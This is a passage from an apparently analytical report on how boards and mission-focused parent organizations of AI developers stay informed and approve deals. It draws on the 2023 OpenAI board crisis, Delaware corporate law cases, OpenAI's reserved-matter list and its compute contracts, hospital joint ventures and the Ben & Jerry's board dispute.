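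When Toner repeated her accusations in 2024, OpenAI cited this finding in reply, but it doesn't contradict her. She was complaining about what Altman had told the board, and WilmerHale didn't include statements to the board among those it ruled out as a cause of his firing. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public announcement, which accused Altman of a lack of candor, accurately gave its reasons. This means the directors sincerely held that view, but it doesn't settle whether they were right.

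The finding about product safety is harder to reconcile with McCauley's testimony, because three of the six incidents she confirmed involved safety reviews. Both can be true if the directors worried mainly about whether they could trust Altman's account of the reviews, and did not think any particular product was dangerous. Toner has also denied that a technical breakthrough frightened the board.

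People disagree about how independent the review was. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two new directors who hired WilmerHale, had no part in the events before the dismissal. But Taylor texted with Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, the weekend after it about who should sit on a new board. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor could be impartial, because she recalled him saying he had known Altman for a long time. Sutskever knew of no reason to question either man's independence. Taylor, who became the board's chair, said the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). Without the full report, outsiders can't check what WilmerHale found about ChatGPT, India or the DSB.

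### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they also needed someone to run the company, employees willing to stay and a supplier of computing power, and within three days all three were in doubt.

Employees had a lot of money at risk. The dismissal coincided with a tender offer, in which staff could sell some of their shares, and turmoil at the company threatened the value of that sale. That weekend, while Microsoft discussed hiring Altman and most of the staff, Lightcap texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares. Split equally among 750 people, the $25 billion would be about $33 million each, though actual holdings must have varied widely.

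Employees revolted for reasons besides money. Many admired Altman, and the board had given them little reason to prefer its judgment to his. Sutskever testified that he hadn't worried about his own equity that Saturday, although he had more than almost anyone.

Microsoft had by then agreed to invest $13 billion in OpenAI. When Nadella offered jobs to the entire staff, employees could threaten to leave without giving up their work. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that more than 750 signed a letter saying they might leave, a higher count than Fan and Nguyen's. According to Piedmont Exedra, Nadella testified that he wanted to protect Microsoft's investment, which was his duty to its shareholders. The directors, whose duty was to OpenAI's mission, depended on a company that had to serve its own investors.

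The board also lost Murati, whom it had named interim chief executive. Her complaints had helped persuade the directors to act, but she wanted them to justify the decision publicly before she would support it. They thought she was the best person to justify it, by telling employees what she had told the board. She didn't, and her name came first on the employees' letter. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and that "she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust, and that OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart.

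The directors looked for alternatives. They appointed Emmett Shear, an outsider, as interim chief executive and discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and that the talks ended very quickly. When executives argued that letting OpenAI collapse would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied, in Sutskever's account, that it could be consistent. In principle, a mission board has to accept that possibility, since it exists to serve a purpose rather than to preserve a company. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued similar work outside any mission board's control, so it is hard to see how the collapse would have made AI safer.

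Sutskever then changed sides because he believed OpenAI would be destroyed. Altman agreed to return if the old board was replaced by one that "would work with me". Musk's lawyer used the texts among Altman, Nadella and Taylor to suggest that the board's control was not real. Altman answered that he needed reassurance before returning, and that the board that fired him had itself appointed the new members and rehired him, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. He was right about the formal procedure, but the directors made those appointments under the threat of losing nearly all of OpenAI's employees.

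Over several years, OpenAI had come to depend on Microsoft and had given its employees a stake in the company, through deals that each had a good commercial reason. Together, these deals made it very damaging to dismiss the chief executive. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors knew that Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and that employees held shares, so in this case they had the facts but failed to work out the consequences.

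### Four ways the board went uninformed

| Failure | Case | Main evidence | Still disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told | Launch of ChatGPT | Testimony of Toner, Zilis and McCauley | Whether Altman had reason to think it important |
| Not told | GPT-4 test in India | Testimony of Campbell and McCauley | When Altman knew, and how he explained it |
| Told late | Executives' complaints about Altman | Murati's 2022 document; Sutskever's testimony | How far they concerned honesty and not just management |
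| Told wrongly | Approval of three GPT-4 enhancements | McCauley's testimony | What the DSB had approved |
| Told wrongly, though not directly | Legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's testimony and screenshots | Whether Altman lied or misunderstood |
| Never asked | Altman's side of the story, and the likely reaction of staff and Microsoft | WilmerHale's findings; Sutskever's testimony | Whether a hearing would have let Altman block the dismissal |

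The outside directors also did not know that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund until D'Angelo asked how the fund worked.

More frequent reports from Altman could have prevented the surprise over ChatGPT and perhaps the one over India. They would not have helped the directors catch the wrong statements, because the directors would still have had only his word. To check those statements, they needed the DSB's records or a conversation with Kwon. Sutskever's memo had named Kwon, and they could have called him before they voted.

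## What the law entitles directors and parent organizations to know

If OpenAI's outside directors had asked for the Deployment Safety Board's approvals in November 2023, executives would have had little legal ground to refuse. Directors have broad rights to information about their company, and its officers must tell them important facts even if they don't ask. A parent organization has much weaker rights against its subsidiary, which is a problem for bodies such as the OpenAI Foundation that sit one level above the company signing the contracts. Most of the relevant law is Delaware's because OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are both Delaware corporations. The state's Court of Chancery hears corporate disputes without a jury.

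### What officers must tell the board

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Officers are agents of their company, which acts through its board. Section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, sets out an agent's duty to inform. Laster (2023) quotes the section in full in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Agents must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that they know, have reason to know or should know. The duty applies if they have reason to know that the principal would want the facts, or if the facts are material to their work. It does not apply if disclosure would violate a superior duty to someone else.

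In the fictional example, the chief executive plainly had to report a $40 billion contract, because any board would want to know about it. The duty to report a promised launch date or a supplier that staff rejected is less clear. The board can remove much of the doubt by adopting a resolution that lists the kinds of commitment it wants reported. Officers then know what the board wants, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) include a separate duty to follow a principal's lawful instructions.

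An officer who breaks this duty does not necessarily owe damages. Laster cites *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner* (2010), in which the Court of Chancery required gross negligence or disloyalty for liability. A chief executive who lists a deal as an "infrastructure update" because he doubts it will happen is probably guilty of neither, though the board could still dismiss him.

In the McDonald's case, stockholders sued David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, in a *derivative suit*, which is one brought on the company's behalf. They alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Fairhurst argued that only directors had a duty of oversight, but Laster, the judge, held in January 2023 that officers have one too. Officers must try in good faith to set up information systems for their own areas, and must deal with warning signs or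 report them upward. They may also have to speak up about a particularly serious sign outside their area.

At an AI developer, this duty would cover a head of safety who learned that a team had skipped a required review. Laster's rule allows officers to report either to a more senior officer or to the board, but reporting to a more senior officer is of little use if the chief executive is the problem. A board can fix this by instructing certain officers to report to it directly.

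### Executives who kept their boards in the dark

Courts have sometimes undone deals because executives deceived the board. *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan, Inc.* (Moore, 1989) describes the 1988 auction of Macmillan, a large publisher. The bidders were the press owner Robert Maxwell and the investment firm KKR, whose plan would give Macmillan's senior managers up to 20% of the new company. On the evening final bids were due, Macmillan's chief executive, Edward Evans, telephoned KKR and revealed Maxwell's offer. The next day, a financial adviser assured the board that both bidders had received identical information. Evans and the company's president knew this was false but did not correct it.

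The directors accepted KKR's offer and granted it a lock-up, an option to buy several Macmillan divisions that would deter other bidders. Two days later, KKR itself disclosed the phone call in a public filing. The directors decided that the call had made no difference and kept the agreement, but the Delaware Supreme Court held the lock-up invalid. Moore also blamed the supposedly independent directors for failing to oversee the auction. Earlier that year, a committee of them had hired a financial adviser without knowing that the firm had already spent more than 500 hours working with management.

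Conrad Black chaired Hollinger International, which owned the *Daily Telegraph*, and held about 73% of the company's votes through a chain of holding companies. He had promised in writing to lead a sale process for the equal benefit of all stockholders. Strine (2004) found in *Hollinger International v. Black* that he instead diverted an interested buyer, the Barclay brothers, into a deal for one of his own holding companies and misrepresented facts to the board. When the directors tried to stop him, he used his votes to change the bylaws so that any significant decision required a unanimous board vote.

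Strine blocked the sale, held the bylaw changes ineffective and let the board keep its defense against the takeover. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision, as *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court in Hollinger Case* (2005) reports. The case protects boards from executives who mislead them but also limits controlling parents. If a foundation used its votes to disable a subsidiary's board for an improper purpose, a court could reverse the change.

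These remedies would be harder to obtain against a cloud supplier. Both cases involved control of a company, and Delaware courts look closely at what directors and controlling stockholders do in such cases. Neither sale had closed, and KKR knew about the phone call. A supplier that did not know the chief executive was deceiving his board could rely on apparent authority, and a court would be reluctant to cancel its contract.

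More often, the board's remedy is to dismiss the executive, as in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026). Arthur T. Demoulas ran Market Basket, a profitable chain of ninety supermarkets in New England. He stopped sending the board annual budgets once the company had repaid the loan whose terms required them. Directors learned of new property purchases when the public did. He brought no other managers to board meetings, and his personal lawyer usually drafted the minutes.

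The secrecy about property probably had a commercial reason, since rival bidders might otherwise have heard of the plans. The finance chief did give the board some general figures on capital spending. But the directors also wanted to know about future budgets and who would succeed Demoulas, and for years he resisted telling them.

An earlier board had fired Demoulas in 2014, partly for withholding information. Employees walked out, customers stayed away and the company nearly went bankrupt before he and his sisters bought out the relatives who opposed him. In 2025 a new board heard rumors of another walkout. It formed a committee of three outside directors, suspended Demoulas during an outside investigation, hired public relations advisers and made detailed plans for keeping control. It later dismissed him, and in April 2026 Laster upheld both the suspension and the dismissal. Laster also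 held that directors may judge for themselves how much information is worth gathering before they act.

OpenAI's directors faced a similar revolt in 2023 with much less preparation. They also had no group of owners behind them comparable to Demoulas's three sisters, who owned about 60% of Market Basket's stock and supported a change.

### What directors can inspect

Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, directors may examine their company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. If the company refuses, it has to prove that the purpose is improper. A director in the fictional example who had heard of the negotiation could therefore ask for the draft computing contract and the offers that staff rejected.

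Other directors can sometimes restrict this access. For instance, a company may withhold its lawyers' advice about a dispute with one of its directors from that director. At Market Basket, the three outside directors excluded a colleague from their committee for five months because they thought he would pass information to Demoulas. Laster considers taking part in deliberations a director's most fundamental right, but held that the majority could exclude a director for a rational reason. He added that a long exclusion from a committee with the board's full powers would be harder to defend. Directors with close ties to a mission board could face similar treatment if their colleagues feared they would leak commercial secrets.

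Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. Part-time directors could hardly do their jobs without this protection, but it gives them less reason to check what they hear. They lose it when they have good reason to doubt the officer. For example, directors who had caught a chief executive misdescribing safety reviews could not safely rely on his next assurance without looking at the records.

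### The duty to set up a reporting system

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who had no reason for suspicion did not need to install "a corporate system of espionage". The Court of Chancery reinterpreted this rule in *Caremark* (1996). Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that gives them timely and accurate information about legal compliance and business performance.

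*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) divided claims for breach of this duty into two kinds:

- **Information-systems claims** allege that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system.
- **Red-flags claims** allege that the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it or to act on the warnings it produced.

Both require bad faith, so it isn't enough to show that the directors were careless or that the system worked badly. Allen acknowledged that this test was "quite high" but thought it probably benefited stockholders, because it would make capable people more willing to join boards. That argument also applies to mission boards, whose members usually have less to gain financially from serving.

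In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim go ahead. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it, and managers did not pass on warnings from inspections. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the court called food safety "mission critical", and many people wrongly concluded that the duty covers only risks of that kind.

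In March 2023 Laster corrected this misunderstanding in a second McDonald's decision, but he dismissed the claims against the directors. They had discussed harassment at several meetings in 2019, while management revised its policies, hired outside experts and introduced training. The stockholders called these efforts inadequate, but Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* explains that this criticism did not amount to alleging bad faith.

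Laster then dismissed the rest of the suit, including the claims against former officers. A claim for harm to the company belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to sue. Stockholders can take over only if the board wrongly refuses or if they show that asking it would be futile, usually because too many directors have a conflict of interest. According to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023), the court dismissed the suit because the stockholders had not shown futility. The litigation established that officers have a duty of oversight, but the stockholders recovered nothing from Fairhurst.

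### How a claim over AI safety reporting would fare

Suppose the fictional AI company releases a model without a required safety test, the model causes serious harm, and stockholders sue the directors. The stockholders could easily argue that safety is central to a company whose stated mission is to make AI benefit humanity. An information-systems claim would then depend on whether the board had made any real attempt to receive safety reports. If the board had a safety committee that met a few times a year, the claim would almost certainly fail, even if the reports were thin and executives wrote all of them.

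A red-flags claim would require evidence that the directors knew about the skipped test or similar warnings and consciously did nothing. If executives had hidden the warnings, the directors' ignorance would protect them, and the stronger claim would be against the officers.

The stockholders' case would be stronger if the company had broken the law, for example by ignoring California's requirement that large AI developers report critical safety incidents. Directors may not let a company knowingly break the law, but they have wide discretion over lawful risks. A court would therefore probably treat an unwise but legal release as a business decision.

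These claims are so hard to win that fear of liability gives directors little reason to build more than a basic reporting system. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups. A court could easily tell whether a company had complied, and boards would have to assign someone to safety. But OpenAI already has such a committee, and a committee that relies on executives for information can be as poorly informed as the rest of the board.

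### What a parent can demand as a shareholder

The officers' duty to inform does not automatically extend to the parent. As Laster points out in the Market Basket case, officers and directors are not agents of the stockholders. An executive who works for both companies also owes the parent duties, but one employed only by the subsidiary answers to the subsidiary's board. A parent that can replace that board has considerable informal influence, and few executives would casually refuse its questions. If they did, a parent with no special rights would have to make the same kind of demand as any other stockholder.

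Section 220 requires stockholders to state a proper purpose under oath. If the purpose is to investigate wrongdoing, they need some credible evidence of it, which is hard to get for a parent that only wonders what executives have signed. The company has five business days to respond before the stockholder can go to court, and a lawsuit can take months.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed what stockholders can obtain. The amended section lists the records that count, including:

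- the company's charter and bylaws
- minutes of board and committee meetings
- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with its decisions
- annual financial statements for the past three years

A stockholder must now describe the records with reasonable particularity and show that they relate specifically to the stated purpose. To get anything beyond the list, such as an executive's emails, the stockholder generally has to show a compelling need, and has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are necessary and essential. Supporters of the change argued that broad demands had become an expensive way to look for grounds to sue. Critics answered that misconduct often does not appear in formal board records.

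The critics' point is especially serious for a mission board because the amended right is least useful for commitments that executives make without consulting any board. If the operating company's board approved the $40 billion contract, the parent could ask for the papers that board received. There might be no such papers if the chief executive signed alone.

Even records on the list can arrive incomplete. In the McDonald's case, the company gave stockholders documents with parts blacked out as irrelevant, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. One memo of just over a page, written for a meeting about the company's reputation as an employer, had five of these redactions. Laster thought the company should probably have produced the whole memo.

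A parent that wants more information than the law provides has to secure it in a contract or the subsidiary's charter, preferably before it gives up other sources of influence. Market Basket's lender got an annual budget through its loan documents, but the directors could not get one from Demoulas once the loan ended. A mission board could require a monthly list of commitments above a certain size, copies of letters of intent, and direct access to the finance and safety staff. The right to approve particular deals also gives a board information, since executives have to explain a deal to get consent. The subsidiary's confidentiality agreements with suppliers would need to allow disclosure to the parent, or executives could cite them as a reason to refuse.

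### Who can sue when the parent is a charity

A charity that owns shares can sue as a stockholder. The OpenAI Foundation could bring a derivative suit against the PBC's officers or directors, subject to the same hurdles as in the McDonald's case. Delaware law also lets holders of at least 2% of a PBC's shares sue over its directors' duty to weigh the public benefit, and the Foundation's stake at closing was far above that threshold. But the Foundation's board would have to decide to sue, and most of its directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they might have to decide whether to sue themselves.

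The Foundation is a charity, so it has no shareholders who could step in if its directors neglected their duties. The attorney general can sue to protect a charity's assets and purpose, and has investigative powers that private plaintiffs lack. Some states also let an individual director sue. In California, one director can sue for breach of the charitable trust even if the rest of the board objects.

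Donors usually cannot sue unless they attached enforceable conditions to their gifts, and members of the public generally cannot sue merely because they would benefit from the mission. These limits protect charities from repeated lawsuits by people who dislike their decisions. Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, took a charitable trust claim to a jury but lost because he had waited too long to sue. An employee or citizen who discovered that executives had hidden a major commitment from the Foundation would normally have to persuade a director or an attorney general to act.

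## Which deals need the mission board's approval before signature

A parent that relies on its rights as a stockholder usually learns about a contract after executives have signed it. To approve or reject the contract beforehand, the parent needs signing it to be a *reserved matter*, a decision the operating company may not take without the mission board's prior approval. Paragraph 7 of the MOU lists the OpenAI Foundation's reserved matters. The list protects the Foundation's control of the company fairly well, but it leaves out most of the contracts that could later make a safety delay unaffordable.

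### How a reserved matter works

Suppose the fictional company's charter requires the mission board's written approval before the company commits more than $1 billion to computing. A five-year contract at $300 million a year exceeds that limit if the company counts the full $1.5 billion, but not if it counts only one year's payments. The drafters also have to say whether letters of intent, optional extensions and cancellation fees count. The best measure is probably the cost of backing out, because that cost would later put pressure on the board to release a model.

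Executives see a contract first, so in practice they decide whether to send it to the mission board. A chief executive who honestly regards a deal as routine won't ask for approval. The company can reduce this risk by having its top lawyer certify whether each large contract is on the list of deals that need approval, and by letting the mission board's chair settle doubtful cases. The mission board should also have a deadline for deciding, perhaps ten business days, since few suppliers will hold an offer open indefinitely.

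If executives sign a deal without the mission board's approval, a supplier that didn't know about the internal policy requiring it could still rely on apparent authority to enforce the deal. That would be harder if the restriction were in the charter, a public document that the supplier's lawyers could have read.

Some companies go further and declare unapproved contracts void. In *CompoSecure v. CardUX* (2018), a maker of metal payment cards tried to get out of a sales contract by arguing that it had never obtained the approvals its operating agreement required. The Delaware Supreme Court held that if the agreement's "void" clause applied, nothing the company did afterward could make the contract valid. Legislators have since softened that rule. The trial court then found that the clause didn't cover this contract, and the company had to pay. A mission board would do better to make its approval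 a condition of the supplier's contract taking effect. The supplier then can't claim it didn't know approval was required, and neither side has to litigate whether a "void" clause applies.

### How far a board may contract away its decisions

Delaware law puts a company's board in charge of its business unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. A mission board's veto takes away part of that power, so it matters which document contains the veto.

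In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), a stockholder challenged an agreement that an investment bank had signed with its founder, Ken Moelis, just before it went public in 2014. The agreement required his consent for eighteen kinds of action, including dividends, senior appointments and the annual budget. Laster, the judge in the McDonald's case, held that a company could not hand over so much of its board's authority by contract. He distinguished the agreement from ordinary commercial contracts, which may also restrict a company but don't decide who runs it. He wrote that most of the vetoes would have been valid in the charter, for example as the rights of a special class of stock.

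Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature responded to Laster's decision within months. Since August 2024, Section 122(18) of the corporation statute has let a company give current or future stockholders approval rights by contract. The board must receive something in return, the contract may not do anything that a charter could not, and directors keep their fiduciary duties. Critics objected that a board could now give up much of its power without a stockholder vote. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late.

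The Foundation's rights under paragraph 7 are in the PBC's charter, attached to the Class N stock, so they would have been safe even under Laster's ruling. The SSC's right to approve safety decisions depends on a contract between the Foundation and the PBC, and section 122(18) makes that right more legally secure.

The same section could also weaken a mission board, because it lets the operating company give investors vetoes. Microsoft's old veto over OpenAI's restructuring shows how much such a right can matter. Granting an investor a veto should therefore be a reserved matter. Paragraph 7 doesn't list this, and would cover it only if the company put the veto in its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harmed the Foundation.

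### Paragraph 7, item by item

Under the MOU with the Attorney General of California, the PBC needs the Foundation's prior written approval for six things, as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock:

1. **Amending the PBC's Corporate Governance Guidelines.** These are the board's rules for its own work, so their value to the Foundation depends on what they contain.
2. **Amending the article of the charter that states the mission.**
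3. **Selling the company or its material assets.** The PBC needs approval before it signs a definitive agreement for such a sale or for a "Deemed Liquidation Event". In venture capital charters, that term usually means a merger that gives control to new owners, or a sale or exclusive license of substantially all the company's assets.
4. **Issuing more Class N stock.** A second holder could dilute the Foundation's power to choose directors.
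5. **Creating or issuing other stock that votes on directors.** There are exceptions for Class B common stock, including stock issued to pay for acquisitions.
6. **Changing the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.**

Five of the six items protect the Foundation's power or the wording of the mission. Only the third is mainly about business deals, and it concerns what the company sells. The list doesn't limit how much the PBC may spend or borrow, or how long it may bind itself. According to the MOU, other documents describe these rights further, and those documents may define "material assets", which the MOU does not.

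A multi-year cloud purchase would not need the Foundation's approval under paragraph 7, whatever its price, because the company gives up none of its assets, at least at first. If the company later fell behind on payments and had to sell part of the business, item 3 would apply, but by then the Foundation would have few good choices.

The same is true of a chip purchase paid for partly in equity. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the chip maker AMD is unusual because the seller gives shares to the buyer. OpenAI can receive up to 160 million AMD shares in stages, which depend on AMD's share price and on OpenAI buying and installing chips with a total power demand of up to 6 gigawatts. This works like a discount for buying more, so if OpenAI slowed down, it would give up shares as well as computing power. Paragraph 7 doesn't cover the arrangement because AMD issues the stock. If the PBC paid a supplier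 in its own voting shares, item 5 might apply.

It is less clear whether an exclusive license needs approval. Under the usual definition, an exclusive license would be a Deemed Liquidation Event if it covered substantially all of OpenAI's technology. A license to sell one model in one industry would not qualify, even if it lasted ten years and barred the company from withdrawing the model. Executives could also argue that a license is not a "sale" of material assets.

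A defense contract, like a server lease, transfers no assets, but it may matter more to the mission. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC reviewed its contract with the Pentagon. The SSC could have claimed a say if the contract was a safety or security matter, but OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of that phrase. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that the phrase could give the SSC a veto over a large part of the business, because many AI projects involve safety issues. But the committee can hardly veto a contract if nobody has told it that the contract raises a safety question.

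### Who approved OpenAI's compute contracts

In September and October 2025 OpenAI announced several very large deals. Gizmodo listed a $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, a reported $10 billion agreement with Broadcom for custom chips, and a plan for Nvidia to invest $100 billion while OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts of computing. The Oracle contract and the $250 billion Azure contract together came to $550 billion in cloud purchases. According to The Decoder, Altman committed the company to roughly $600 billion in data center spending that year, twenty times its revenue target for 2026.

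OpenAI continued to make computing deals after its recapitalization. In August 2026 it agreed to take up to about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity from a complex in Pike County, Ohio, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Nvidia is backing the first phase with as much as $105 billion. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that the lease runs for 20 years and that Nvidia will be the site's exclusive chip supplier. In November, OpenAI also agreed to take 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity from a smaller provider for six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026).

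None of these reports gives a date on which either OpenAI board approved a contract. PYMNTS relayed in April 2026 that directors had raised questions about the data center deals "in recent months". That was well after executives had signed the main 2025 contracts. According to the column in ThePrint, Altman seems to have left the finance chief, Sarah Friar, out of some conversations about data center spending, though both deny any discord.

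The board may well have voted on the largest contracts, since suppliers' lawyers normally ask for proof of approval, but this is an inference. Even if it did, a vote on a finished contract would show little about whether directors could still have changed it. The timing of a deal also affects which board had the power to object. When OpenAI made the Oracle and AMD deals, the nonprofit's board still managed the whole enterprise and could have insisted on approving anything. By the time of the Ohio lease, the Foundation had only the powers listed in paragraph 7, which doesn't mention leases.

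The Nvidia plan shows why a mission board would want to see a deal before the final contract. It began as a letter of intent, and by early 2026 the $100 billion had become a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The parties could still change the terms substantially after they announced the deal. By contrast, AMD described its deal from the outset as a "definitive agreement". Item 3 requires approval only for definitive agreements, so a deal would reach the board after most of the opportunity to change its terms had passed.

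### How small contracts add up

Suppose the fictional company's mission board has to approve any computing contract worth more than $1 billion over its full term. In one year, executives sign six contracts with six suppliers:

| Month | Yearly payment | Years | Contract total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $180 million | 5 | $900 million | $0.90 billion |
| March | $160 million | 5 | $800 million | $1.70 billion |
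| April | $240 million | 4 | $960 million | $2.66 billion |
| June | $150 million | 6 | $900 million | $3.56 billion |
| September | $140 million | 6 | $840 million | $4.40 billion |
| November | $190 million | 5 | $950 million | $5.35 billion |

Each of the six contracts is below the $1 billion limit, so none needs the mission board's approval. But together they commit the company to paying $5.35 billion, more than five times the limit. Once all six are running, the company must pay $1.06 billion a year. The executives may not have planned to avoid the board's approval, since buying from several suppliers is often sensible.

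A cumulative threshold solves most of the problem. Suppose the board must also approve any contract that would take new computing commitments above $2 billion in a rolling twelve-month period. Executives can sign the January and March contracts without asking, but the April contract would bring the total to $2.66 billion, so it needs approval. If the board approves it after reviewing all three, the count can restart at zero. The June and September contracts then add up to $1.74 billion, and the November contract would raise the total to $2.69 billion and need approval. The board decides twice that year, and executives can never commit more than $2 billion between approvals.

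Executives could still stay under the limit by spreading contracts over a longer period. The board can prevent this with a second limit on everything the company still owes, regardless of when it signed the contracts. The board could also set a limit in megawatts, which would help when the company doesn't yet know the price or pays partly in shares. OpenAI's 457-megawatt agreement is about 6% the size of the Ohio one, but a dozen like it would supply more than 5 gigawatts.

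A general promise not to evade the list is a poor substitute for these numbers. NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter for venture-backed companies, warns that Delaware courts read such clauses narrowly and that the clauses can encourage claims from disgruntled investors.

A threshold can also be too low. If the board set the cumulative limit at $200 million, it would have to approve every contract in the table and would soon be doing the managers' job. A company might require board approval for every military contract and every promise to release a model by a certain date, whatever the amount, because their importance has little to do with price.

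### Control in hospital joint ventures

Nonprofit hospitals often run facilities jointly with for-profit companies, and a charity that gives control to its partner can lose its tax exemption. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the US courts have therefore had to decide which powers give a charity real control over a business.

In Revenue Ruling 98-15, the IRS compared two invented hospital ventures, each between a charity and a for-profit partner. In the first, the charity keeps its tax exemption. It chooses three of the five directors, the governing documents put charitable purposes ahead of profit, and an independent company manages the hospital. The board must approve budgets, key executives, changes in services and any contract above a fixed yearly amount. In the second, each side chooses three directors, and the for-profit partner's subsidiary runs the hospital under a contract it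 can renew on its own. The top two executives used to work for the for-profit partner, and nothing obliges the venture to put charity first. The charity loses its exemption, even though the board must also approve budgets, key executives and "unusually large contracts".

The Tax Court reached a similar result in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner* (1999), a case about a California surgery center. The charity had half the votes, so it could block proposals but not force the partnership to act. An affiliate of its for-profit partner managed the center under a long contract. The court found that the charity had given up effective control, and an appeals court agreed.

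*St. David's Health Care System v. United States* (2003) was a closer case. St. David's, a hospital charity in Austin, Texas, chose half of the partnership's board and could remove the chief executive. The partnership's documents also required it to serve the community. The appeals court still doubted that this amounted to control and sent the case back for trial. One reason was evidence that the chief executive had not given the board the required yearly reports on charity care, and that St. David's had apparently done nothing about it. A jury later decided in favor of St. David's.

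This test doesn't settle the OpenAI Foundation's own tax status, because the PBC is a corporation that pays tax separately from its owners. It is still a useful comparison. The Foundation chooses all of the PBC's directors, which is more than St. David's or Redlands could do. But the MOU has no equivalent of the first hospital's rule on large contracts, so even the PBC's own board has to approve such contracts only if the PBC's internal rules require it. The cases also show the limits of a veto. A mission board that can only refuse deals cannot make executives negotiate one that allows for a safety delay, though the threat of refusal may persuade them.

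### The split of powers at Ben & Jerry's

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with eleven seats. Unilever filled two and could not remove the other nine directors, who chose their own successors. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways that a majority reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled everything else, including finance and operations.

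The arrangement lasted about twenty years without an open conflict. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a Vermont factory. But the agreement had an overlap, because a trademark license is both a brand decision and a business decision.

In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board had the company announce that it would not renew the contract of its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, because he also sold ice cream in the West Bank. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement against the board's wishes, saying the company would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. Several US states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, and Zinger sued.

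Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by transferring the Israeli business to him, including the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the trademarks. His license had been about to expire, and he could now sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely. The independent board sued on 5 July, after the sale had closed, and asked for an order to stop the transfer. In the merger agreement, the parties had accepted that any breach would cause irreparable damage, which courts normally require before granting such an order. A federal judge in New York still refused in August, finding no irreparable harm.

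The two sides settled that December, but the board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and political statements. In late 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. As Fried and Reiter recount, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit, which removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked the court for permission to challenge the changes.

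Both the board and Unilever could claim that the sale to Zinger fell within their powers, so Unilever, which controlled the assets, got its way. A clearer agreement would have named someone to decide quickly which of them had authority over a deal, and would have prevented Unilever from completing it in the meantime. The independent directors also needed protection against changes to the bylaws. Item 6 of paragraph 7 gives the OpenAI Foundation some protection of this kind.

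### Can a mission board do too much?

Fried and Reiter argue that mission boards can do too much as well as too little. The usual criticism is that they do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter studied what they call guardians, people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Investors can't replace guardians, and nobody can design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity, so guardians may make costly mistakes without losing their positions or any money.

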